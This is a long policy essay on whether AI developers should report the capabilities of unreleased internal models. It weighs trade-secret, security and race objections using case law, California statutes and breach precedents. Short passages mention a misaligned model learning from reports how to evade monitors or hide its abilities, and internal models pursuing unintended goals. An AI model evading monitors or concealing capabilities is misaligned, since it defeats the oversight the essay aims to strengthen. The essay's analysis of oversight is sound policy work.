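# Trade secrets, security and competition as objections to disclosing unreleased AI capabilities

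## What developers are asked to report, and their three objections

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They use new models internally before selling them, and they may never sell some of them. An unreleased capability is something an internal model can do that none of the developer's publicly available models can do yet. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed that developers report on their internal models to someone outside the company. The three objections to these proposals are that reports would expose trade secrets, help spies and attackers, and push rivals to go faster.

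The delay between internal use and release varies considerably. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and they think the period has shortened since. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

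The size of the internal models' lead is harder to establish. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. In one publicly known case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on AECI, a capability index, from late February to late September 2026. That average is of limited use to anyone who has to prepare, because it does not show whether the lead is in cyberattack, biology or writing prose.

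The most obvious reason an internal model can be stronger than a public one is that it is newer, but there are others. Developers add safeguards to public models to detect or block misuse, theft or harmful behaviour, and these often reduce capability somewhat. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also give a model permissions that no customer's copy has, such as running code on company servers or launching training runs. Developers can also use more computing power for each answer, which can raise a model's performance well above what its training alone would suggest. A reporting duty that covered only newly trained models would therefore miss these other sources of capability.

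There is more argument than measurement on whether the gap will widen. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected that a developer able to automate its researchers' work might gain more by keeping its best model than by selling it, and would also stop competitors from using it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months produces a larger gap in ability. The delay has been shorter since GPT-4, which is some evidence against a widening gap, but that evidence comes from very few models.

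### Why oversight starts at release

Most AI rules are based on product law, which assumes that a product begins to endanger people when it is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, attribute the gaps in oversight of internal models to this approach. Release also produces information without any legal requirement, because users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. When a model stays inside the company, officials have none of this information and learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

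The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let officials demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Enforcement would begin only once the company released the system. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing. Some newer laws, including California's SB 53, do cover companies' internal use of AI systems.

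### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, including to build the next model. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) does not require exclusivity. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model carries out "privileged tasks" inside the company: AI research, writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, or maintaining the systems on which all this runs.

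A coding model that anyone can buy and that also writes the training code for its successor falls outside Stix's definition but inside Charnock's. Charnock and colleagues reason that how much autonomy the model gets, and who checks its work, matter just as much when customers can use it too. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that outsiders cannot use. Delaney and colleagues' definition covers unreleased models and any public model that runs internally with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

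Who has to report depends on the wording. Under "exclusively", a developer that gives a model to a few outside partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, could argue that it no longer has to report, even though the public still cannot use the model. The wording of Charnock and colleagues would still cover such a model, but it would also cover models whose capabilities everyone can already test.

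### Adapting to capabilities that outsiders have not seen

One school of thought puts less weight on holding dangerous capabilities back and more on society's ability to cope with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. They favour using many defences at once, and making models pursue the intended goals is only one of them. They say that resilience, the most neglected of these defences, "must become central".

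In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A policy of resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. It would prepare for shocks such as a sudden gain in attackers' abilities or the sudden spread of a capability, for instance through the theft of a model's weights. The tools they propose include early warning systems, reports of adverse events, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and incentives for defenders such as software makers to adopt AI themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extended the idea from catastrophes to more diffuse risks.

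Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in web browsers without human help. If its developer releases it, browser makers can run it on their own code, security firms can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and legislators have something concrete to respond to. If the developer keeps it internal, browser makers do not know that they need to find and fix these flaws quickly. Much of Kapoor and colleagues' approach depends on their expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available.

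METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, used the example of image generators to make a similar point in January 2025. People who do not know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene are easier to fool, because they have less reason to distrust the pictures they see.

An AI capability can threaten people outside the company before its release, so preparation shouldn't wait until then. According to METR, thieves may take the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may itself pursue goals that nobody intended. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased models, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Another developer may also reach the same capability a few months later and sell it. Resilience therefore depends on some outsider learning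 of the capability early, even if no outsider can use it.

### The three objections

Charnock and colleagues favour disclosure, but they set out a version of each objection and tie it to particular kinds of information.

The first objection is that reporting could expose trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable measures to protect. A report on how a developer divides its computing power, or on where in the training process it uses its own models, could reveal its research strategy to competitors, including a large new training run long before release. Competitors would then learn for free what the developer paid to learn through failed experiments, and a court could not take that knowledge away from them.

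Another objection is security. Thieves can use a report that identifies the strongest model and its strengths to decide what to steal. They can also learn what to evade from a description of the monitors and classifiers around that model, as can a misaligned model that reads it.

The competition objection, unlike the other two, does not depend on harm to the developer that reports. It is that disclosure could send race signals, meaning information about one developer's progress that leads a rival company or state to speed up or to cut safety work. If a developer reports that it has moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, competitors may feel compelled to do the same. In its strongest form, the objection is that a rule meant to make AI safer would leave every developer less time for safety work.

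Charnock and colleagues also record a worry that a report might embarrass the company by showing weak safeguards or little human oversight. This is separate from the three objections, though a company can redact information for either kind of reason.

### Existence and method

Much of the argument depends on the difference between the fact that a developer has reached a capability and how it got there. In the browser example, the capability can be stated in one sentence: an internal model finds exploitable flaws in up-to-date browsers without human help. The method is the training data, rewards, computing power and software tools that produced this result. A browser maker can act on that sentence without knowing the method, which a rival developer would very much want to learn.

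The trade-secret objection applies mainly to disclosing how a developer achieved a capability. The competition objection applies even to a bare statement that the capability exists, because rivals learn from it that the goal is within reach. Thieves also learn where to look, and METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some protection.

Disclosing that a capability exists can also hint at how it was built, since an expert may be able to guess the method from enough detail, such as scores on many tests, dates and the cost of each run. Details of how a safeguard works fit neither category, because they don't explain how the developer reached the capability, though an attacker would value them. Charnock and colleagues separate these details from the training practices that shape a model's general behaviour, which can usually be described without revealing a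 particular weakness.

### What, to whom, when and in how much detail

"Disclosure" covers four decisions, and people on opposite sides often have different ones in mind.

Charnock and colleagues sort the content of the report into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. From a longer list, they pick four questions that they think would be of high value while placing little burden on the company: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safety mitigations are in place, which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the first is directly about unreleased capabilities.

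Disclosure also varies in who can read the information. Public disclosure makes it available to anyone, including rivals and foreign states. Confidential reporting gives it to a named recipient who has a duty not to pass it on. That recipient may be a regulator or an outside assessor, which is an independent organisation given access to internal models or records so that it can report on them.

Stix and colleagues want developers to share a description of the system with selected staff and government agencies before internal deployment begins. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also let developers give some facts to regulators at once and to the public after a short delay. METR compares this kind of staged disclosure to the way security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before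 they tell the public.

A developer can vary the level of detail in a report without changing anything else about it. It can state how many hours of computing time it gives to internal models, or report only a normalised trend. It can also write one full document and redact passages before a wider audience sees it.

The strength of these objections depends most on who receives the report. The race objection applies mainly to public disclosure, because rivals cannot react to a report they never read. It also applies if the report leaks or goes to a government that is itself in the race. The trade-secret objection is also strongest against publication, which ends secrecy permanently. It still has some force against confidential reporting, because an official may leak the report or leave for a competitor, and a public records law may force the agency to release it.

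Of the three objections, the security objection keeps the most force when reports are confidential. A confidential report keeps the details from the public, but it also creates a second copy outside the developer's defences. A regulator that collects such reports from several developers holds a list of the models most worth stealing and the measures protecting them. Delaney and colleagues still choose a confidential annex for measures against malicious insiders, because publication would show those insiders how to get around them.

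## Testing a claim that a report would expose trade secrets

A developer that says a report would expose its trade secrets is making a legal claim that others can check. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives the two conditions that American trade-secret laws share, though the laws differ in detail. The information must be secret, meaning that the company guards it and the public does not already know it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, so that the company would lose something if a competitor learned it. Nearly any information can meet these conditions, including knowledge of what does not work. Neither condition concerns public safety, so the passage that outsiders most need to read can be a genuine trade secret.

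The claim also depends on who will read the report. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a company loses its right in a secret when it tells people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A report to readers who have that duty therefore leaves the right in place.

### Five kinds of information

Model weights meet both conditions easily. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that whoever copies them gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took. Developers also have few other legal protections for weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, which weights lack because a mathematical process produces them, and that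 patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. But few reporting proposals would have developers hand over weights, so a developer that cites them to oppose a written report is usually defending something nobody has requested.

A training method usually qualifies as a trade secret too. Toner notes that the valuable part may be a single sentence, so even a short summary can give it away. But knowledge that is general in an industry cannot be a trade secret, and researchers take what they know about methods with them when they change employers. A method that was secret when the developer trained the model may be common knowledge by the time the report is due.

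Safety-testing procedures are harder to judge. Hattingh thinks that procedures can qualify as trade secrets, but the company still has to show what a rival would gain. Sometimes the rival would only save the modest cost of inventing the test. The gain is larger if the test could also be used to train models. For example, a program that checks whether a model has broken into a browser can also be used to reward a model for doing so.

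Trade-secret law covers business strategy as well as inventions, so it can cover the share of computing power that a developer uses internally. Charnock and colleagues worry that such figures could reveal a large training run long before release, which would be a real competitive loss. The trade-secret claim is weaker for older or less precise figures, and it fails if executives have already given the number to investors or journalists.

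Hattingh argues that the bare fact that a capability exists can qualify as a trade secret, although it looks like the weakest candidate because it contains no method. The fact meets both conditions if the developer treats it as secret and would lose its competitive edge if it were revealed. This applies even to a capability that the developer is still pursuing. Knowing that a goal is within reach is worth money to a rival, which can drop other projects and concentrate on that one. The older definition that the Supreme Court quoted in Monsanto covers a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses. A single fact about what a model can do fits that wording awkwardly, so whether it qualifies may depend on which law applies.

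Companies often reveal the capabilities of their unreleased models themselves. Once the public knew that an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic could no longer claim as a trade secret that its internal model could do mathematics at that level, though it could still claim the training method as one.

### Secrets worth keeping

A developer can meet the legal test for a trade secret and still have a weak case for withholding the information. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate in April 2026 that intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information that could help governments and the public understand and reduce the risks of AI.

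She said this at a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, and she spent most of her testimony arguing for better protection of secrets. She wants companies to guard their weights, algorithms, training data and chip designs more closely, and the government to help them. She also opposes forcing companies to disclose anything that would damage their competitiveness.

Toner can hold both positions because she thinks the information outsiders need hardly overlaps with what competitors want. Outsiders need the results of capability and risk tests, the goals developers train their models to pursue, and developers' reasons for thinking their precautions are enough. She adds data on internal use of AI, including progress towards automating AI research, and reports from whistleblowers. Competitors want architectures, training recipes, datasets and the models themselves. This is close to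 the distinction between the existence of a capability and the method behind it.

The overlap is larger than Toner allows in at least one place. Competitors can use a figure for how much AI speeds up a developer's own research to learn which investments pay off. And if Hattingh is right that the existence of a capability can be a trade secret, then some of the test results that Toner wants developers to share are legally trade secrets. Toner's argument works better as a claim about how much harm disclosure does than as a claim about legal status. She also chooses who should see information according to the harm disclosure could do. The public would see most of it, the government would see tests that bear on national security, and an auditor working inside the company under a non-disclosure agreement would see sensitive material.

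### What a promise of secrecy costs

An American legislature that agrees with Toner must still comply with the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court decided in Monsanto that the clause protects trade secrets that state law treats as property.

Monsanto made pesticides. To sell them it had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that registration required. It sued to stop the agency from publishing these data or using them to assess other companies' applications. The Court looked at what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each batch. Lawyers call this a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". The statute had changed twice, so the answer depended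 on the date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing on disclosure of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise not to publish data that company and agency agreed were trade secrets | Yes, unless the government paid for the loss |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the agency could publish most safety data | No |

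In the middle period, Monsanto had relied on an explicit promise. After the 1978 amendment, it knew the terms and accepted them in return for a registration, so publication on those terms took nothing it had a right to keep. The Court's treatment of the earliest data is more surprising, because the law then gave the agency no authority to publish them. The Court reasoned that pesticides had long been heavily regulated and a matter of public concern, so a company in the industry should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure.

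The Supreme Court held that the lower court had been wrong to stop the agency, because Monsanto could claim compensation under the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the federal government for money. The government could therefore break its promise if it paid compensation. Hattingh overstates the outcome by writing that the Court struck down part of the law.

The 1978 amendment is also a useful model for drafting a reporting duty. It gave qualified people access to safety data on request, but kept manufacturing processes confidential unless the agency's head found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. It also barred the agency from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitting company's consent.

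### How tobacco companies won without a promise

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in every brand, in order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if they had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued before handing anything over. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled for them even though the state had not promised to keep the lists secret.

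Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, looked at the law as a whole to decide whether the companies could reasonably have expected secrecy. Massachusetts had protected trade secrets since at least 1868. The federal government collected only a combined list of ingredients that did not identify brands. Texas collected lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential, and federal food law allowed manufacturers to write "spices" or "flavoring" instead of naming each ingredient. Given this record, Torruella could not say that the companies had been unreasonable to expect secrecy.

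He added that the expectation and the likely financial loss alone might not have been enough. He decided as he did because publication would destroy the secrets completely, while the state had to show only that publication "could" do some good. He might have reconsidered if the law had been tailored to promote health and had been the best way to do so. The companies already complied with the confidential Texas scheme and with a Minnesota law that provided for publishing only the use of a few named substances. Massachusetts had not shown that rules of this kind would fail.

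The decision gives less guidance than its result suggests, because the judges disagreed about the test. According to Musser, one judge in the majority treated forced publication as a total loss of property, which is a taking without any weighing of interests, while the other, Torruella, weighed the interests. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) noted that the dissenting judge agreed with Torruella on the test but not on the result, so two of the three judges thought the public's interest counted. The decision also does not bind federal courts in California or New York. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets.

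### Promising secrecy now and disclosing later

A legislature may want to promise secrecy at first, so that companies report candidly, and publish more once it knows which facts matter. Suppose a state collects capability reports in 2027 under an unconditional promise of secrecy and repeals the promise in 2029. Under Monsanto, the state can set new terms for the 2029 reports, but publishing trade secrets from the 2027 reports could be a taking, for which it would have to pay compensation.

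A safer course is to write the later disclosure into the original law. The law could guarantee that training methods stay confidential indefinitely. It could protect a statement of what an internal model can do only until the developer releases a comparable model, or until a named official finds that publication is necessary to protect the public from a serious risk. A developer that reports on these terms would find it hard to argue later that it expected more confidentiality.

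Musser gives similar advice and would add a way to claim compensation, such as the arbitration in the pesticide statute. A court is less likely to strike down a law that offers compensation. State legislatures need this more than Congress does, because the Tucker Act covers only claims against the federal government. Musser also lists arguments a state could try to defend disclosure without compensation, including ones based on emergencies and the protection of public health, but courts have hardly tested them on trade secrets.

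Monsanto received a registration in return for its pesticide data, and a period of exclusive use for some of that data. Torruella held that permission to sell a lawful product is not a benefit of that kind. Unlike Monsanto, a developer that keeps its model inside the company is not asking to sell it, so the legislature has to offer something else in return for disclosure. Hattingh suggests a registration or protection from liability.

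A law that doesn't address secrecy is also risky. Silence did not protect Monsanto's early data, but pesticides already had a long history of regulation and AI does not. Hattingh fears that unconditional exemptions for trade secrets will create the kind of legal tradition that helped the tobacco companies. If he is right, giving developers a generous exemption today makes it harder for later legislatures to take it away.

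### xAI's suit against California

The first test of these arguments in AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used, covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets. The law does not cover models that stay inside the company, but a ruling on it would affect any duty to publish. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", which closely follows the legal definition of a trade secret.

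On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. As Musser reports, xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened any trade secret. Jones Walker, another law firm, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI has to explain why its situation is different. But the firm sees a stronger point for xAI, which is that the law applies to systems released before it existed, when developers had no notice that they would have to describe their data.

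The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Hattingh thinks a legislature can meet this objection by asking only for factual, non-ideological commercial information with a reasonable connection to safety. The judge took a similar view and considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely than other speech. That reasoning may not fully apply to a public report on an unreleased model, because the model is not on sale and there are no customers to inform.

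*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the takings claim will remain open whatever the court decides. Developers must comply until the court rules. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The state replies that xAI has not yet identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

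In the same month, the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state may require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked the requirement to disclose indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The analogy to AI is loose, but the reporting the court allowed looks more like publishing test results than like publishing a developer's opinion of its own risks.

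### Redaction in published safety frameworks

Most disputes over trade secrets will probably concern a few blacked-out passages and never reach a constitutional court. The largest developers publish safety frameworks describing how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) made this compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

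The developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction in the published version and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules apply to published documents, not to the confidential summaries of internal use that developers send to the state.

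So a developer may not leave a page out without saying so. But the law does not define "trade secret", and it provides no express procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and could presumably argue that an unnecessary redaction makes a framework non-compliant. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the value of a good training method. The five-year rule may matter more in practice, because it preserves evidence of what the developer withheld in case something later goes wrong.

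Pesticide law shows the risk of exempting trade secrets from disclosure without defining them. The EPA thought the exemption in the 1972 statute covered mainly formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies persuaded several courts that it also covered health and safety data. As a result, the agency could not publish much of the evidence it had used to approve pesticides, and Congress amended the law in 1978 partly for that reason.

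### Hattingh's two repairs

In September 2025, shortly before California's bill became law, Hattingh reviewed bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. Hattingh found that all four would let a developer redact a genuine trade secret even if the public could learn nothing about the risk from the remaining text. A developer could also redact information that might not be a trade secret, because there was no procedure for testing the claim. The Michigan and Illinois bills would have required an annual outside audit, but Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle such disputes.

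One of his proposed fixes is a public-interest exception. A developer could not cite trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact the same passage on security grounds. A legislature could also settle some cases in advance, for example by always exempting weights from disclosure and always requiring enough description of the testing techniques to judge whether they are adequate. California already exempts certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and Pennsylvania's storage-tank rules can require disclosure of safety information even if it is a trade secret.

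This wording would also stand up better in court than the tobacco law did. Torruella objected that the tobacco law let the state destroy a secret because publication "could" help, whereas Hattingh's exception applies only where publication is necessary.

The other fix is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could argue its case and propose another way to inform the public, and would then publish the corrected version. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already lets the government challenge trade secret claims and lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

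A developer can reply that having to justify its redactions is worse than not having to disclose anything. To defend a redaction, it must tell officials what the passage contains and why a competitor would want it. The resulting file is more useful to a thief than the original document because it shows which sentences are valuable. The developer also pays lawyers to defend passages that it would otherwise never have written down for outsiders.

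The point about the file is a good reason to let officials read the passage on the developer's premises and keep no copy. The rest of the reply is weaker. SB 53 already requires a published framework and a justification for each redaction, so a right to remain silent is no longer the alternative in California. Hattingh's procedure would also leave the first decision to the developer, and a legislature could limit full reviews to redactions that the attorney general contests. Without such a check, only the company that benefits from a redaction decides whether it was necessary.

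Hattingh would still choose the public-interest exception if he could have only one of the two, because developers would then know from the start that trade secrecy has limits. It would be harder for them to claim later that they had expected complete protection.

### A redacted testing procedure

Suppose a developer has an internal model that may be able to find exploitable flaws in web browsers without human help. The developer's published framework has a heading for this risk, followed by a blacked-out page marked "proprietary evaluation method". The developer says its test is new and very cheap to run, and that any competitor who knew the basic idea could rebuild it. Hattingh uses a similar case to show that a developer might lawfully redact an entire procedure.

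A reviewer should get the unredacted text and assess the trade secret claim separately for each part, even if the developer made a single claim about all of it. The text probably states which ability the developer tests for, the idea behind the test, the tasks, how many attempts the model gets, the score that triggers stronger precautions, and who runs the test and how often.

Some of the information that the developer claims as a trade secret may not be secret. The reviewer can check earlier versions of the framework, research papers and talks by staff, and ask whether outside testers who saw the procedure had agreed to keep it confidential. If last year's framework named the ability and gave the trigger score, the developer cannot now call them secret.

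The developer should say what the secret parts would let a rival do that it cannot do now. xAI lost its first hearing because it could not show this. A rival gains almost nothing from knowing who runs the test or how often, but knowing the basic idea would give it the test itself and perhaps a way to train its own model. If other developers publish similar descriptions without apparent harm, the reviewer should ask why this developer cannot.

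If the idea behind the test is a real trade secret, the reviewer has to decide whether outsiders can judge the risk without knowing it. Browser makers can, since they need to know whether the model found working exploits, not how the developer measured this. Researchers who want to know whether the test could miss a dangerous model need more information. The developer could tell them how often the test failed to flag models already known to have the ability, which would not reveal how the test works. If the developer has never measured this, the redaction may be hiding a weak test, and information is not a trade secret just because disclosing it would embarrass the developer.

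An independent assessor could also read the full procedure in confidence and publish an opinion on it, with redactions like those METR has negotiated with developers. If that gives the public enough information, the idea itself need not be published and Hattingh's exception does not apply. If the developer refuses to let anyone independent read the procedure, the case for publication becomes much stronger. The reviewer should then check whether the state has ever promised to keep this information secret, and whether the law provides for compensation.

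The developer may also object on security grounds, arguing that attackers could exploit the description or that a model could learn from it how to hide its ability. That is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, so the developer should state which ground it relies on for each passage. If only the trade-secret claim for the basic idea holds up, most of the redacted page must be published. The public version would then give the ability, the trigger score, the schedule, the test's error rate and the assessor's opinion, with one paragraph still redacted.

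## Testing a claim that a report would help spies and attackers

A developer that objects on security grounds may mean that a report would help spies choose a target, that it would help attackers plan ways around safeguards, or that someone could steal the report from its recipient. Different passages create these dangers, so an official should ask the developer which danger it means and which sentences create it.

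Spies look for signs of how strong a model is, what it does well and when it will be ready. Timing matters because a model is worth most to a thief before its release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that a rival state that wants to reach the leading edge has to steal the newest internal model, because waiting for the public version would delay it by months. A report can omit the model's internal name, the date its training ended and where the company keeps the weights, but it has to describe the capability to be useful, so some of this danger remains.

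A report on safeguards becomes dangerous when it details how the developer has set up a monitor, what the monitor does not cover, and which weaknesses the developer has found but not yet fixed. Outsiders can judge whether to trust the developer without most of this detail. They need to know what harm each safeguard is meant to prevent, who tested it and how often it failed. A failure rate is of little use to an attacker who does not know which test cases failed. If a developer thinks the rate itself is too dangerous to share, the rate is probably high, and a regulator should know that.

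The danger of a break-in at the recipient depends on what it stores. This is another reason to let officials read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises. The law can also set a date for deleting whatever they keep. The same precautions suit an outside assessor such as METR, which also has to protect developers' confidential material.

### How exposed developers already are

A report adds little danger if thieves can already get the same information from the developer. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale for judging developers' defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

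| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly those of states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same organisations |

Companies have given outsiders little information for placing them on this scale. Delaney and Acharya cite Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5, which describes the model as aligned with SL2. Google was therefore not claiming to stop criminal syndicates, let alone states, though its security may have improved since. The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 excluded states that specifically target the company from its scope. In a joint statement on cryptography in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that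 they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not give a security level.

Delaney and Acharya doubt that any company will reach SL5 by itself, because the measures are extremely expensive and isolated networks slow research. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compared four ways of improving security in the industry and rated self-regulation lowest for the security it would achieve.

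The known incidents mostly involve information about models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said that the agents had not reached weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

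In the same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot (2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested*, reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

These cases suggest that developers guard their model weights better than their internal conversations. Staff discuss unreleased models in messages and meetings in far more detail than a report to a regulator would contain, so a spy who can reach those conversations would learn little more from the report. The known incidents probably understate the problem, because a skilled state would try to hide its intrusions.

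A developer could use the same evidence to defend its objection. If its defences are weak, a report that helps thieves choose targets would do it more harm than it would do a well-guarded company. This is a fair reason to keep precise details out of a public report, but a poor one for telling nobody, because a company that cannot stop a state's hackers most needs outside help.

### Break-ins at government agencies

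The closest American precedent is a breach at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants used a CISA online tool to report which dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them, and an intruder got into it in January 2024. In June, CISA told the companies that the intruder might have seen their chemical surveys, assessments of their security weaknesses, site security plans, and personal details of people they had submitted for vetting. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had copied them.

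Congress had let the legal authority for the chemical programme lapse in July 2023, so for about six months the agency had been storing plants' security plans collected under rules it could no longer enforce. If the original law had set a date for deleting this material, the intruder could have reached much less of it.

In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and copied companies' earnings results before publication. Traders then used the results to buy and sell shares. When it sued in 2019, the SEC put the profits at more than $4 million. A report on an unreleased capability could be valuable in the same way. Anyone who had read a confidential report about weaknesses in encryption a week before the public heard of them could have bet on a fall in bitcoin.

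In January 2021, the federal courts learned that hackers had probably compromised their electronic filing system, which also holds sealed documents. The courts told lawyers to deliver the most sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device, and stored those documents on computers with no network connection. A regulator that receives a few dozen AI reports a year could do the same from the start.

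These cases support the developers' worry. Industry groups have raised the same worry about California's emergency office, which receives confidential summaries under SB 53. The cases also show that the damage depends on what information the agency has collected and how it is stored.

### What a stolen summary is worth

Mitch and colleagues' strictest option would have developers send the government quarterly risk reports. Suppose thieves get one of these reports from the developer whose internal model finds exploitable flaws in browsers. They learn that the model can find these flaws, which teams use it and why the company considers its precautions adequate. To get a model, they still have to break into the developer or train their own.

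Thieves who get into the developer's own systems can take much more. They can use the weights to run the model themselves, without the filters on the public version, and learn the method from the training code and research notes. They might also find a list of browser flaws the model has discovered, which they could exploit the same day. A capability report should never contain such a list. The developer should report each flaw separately to the company that can fix it.

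The summary would mainly help a thief choose a target, and how much it helps depends on the thief. A criminal group with a small budget might attack a different company after reading it. A state that takes AI seriously is presumably already trying to infiltrate all the leading developers, which are few and well known. It would benefit mostly from precise dates, which a quarterly report can leave out.

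Under the same option, developers would also submit their security plans for review and approval. A stolen security plan would help a thief far more than a stolen risk report would, and CISA's intruder may have seen the chemical plants' plans. But Mitch and colleagues also include in-person inspections and government penetration tests, in which officials try to break in to test the defences. Inspectors could read the plan on site, and the agency would need to keep only the result.

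### Whether governments can protect models they do not know about

Delaney and Acharya argue that security is a reason for disclosure. They describe American policymakers as "flying blind", unable to follow what internal models can do or to check how well companies guard them. They argue that the government knows more than any company about how hostile states operate, and that it could share intelligence on current attacks, stage mock ones and help companies reach SL5. To decide which companies to help first, it has to know what capabilities each one has. They also propose using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms could use the new models to find and fix flaws.

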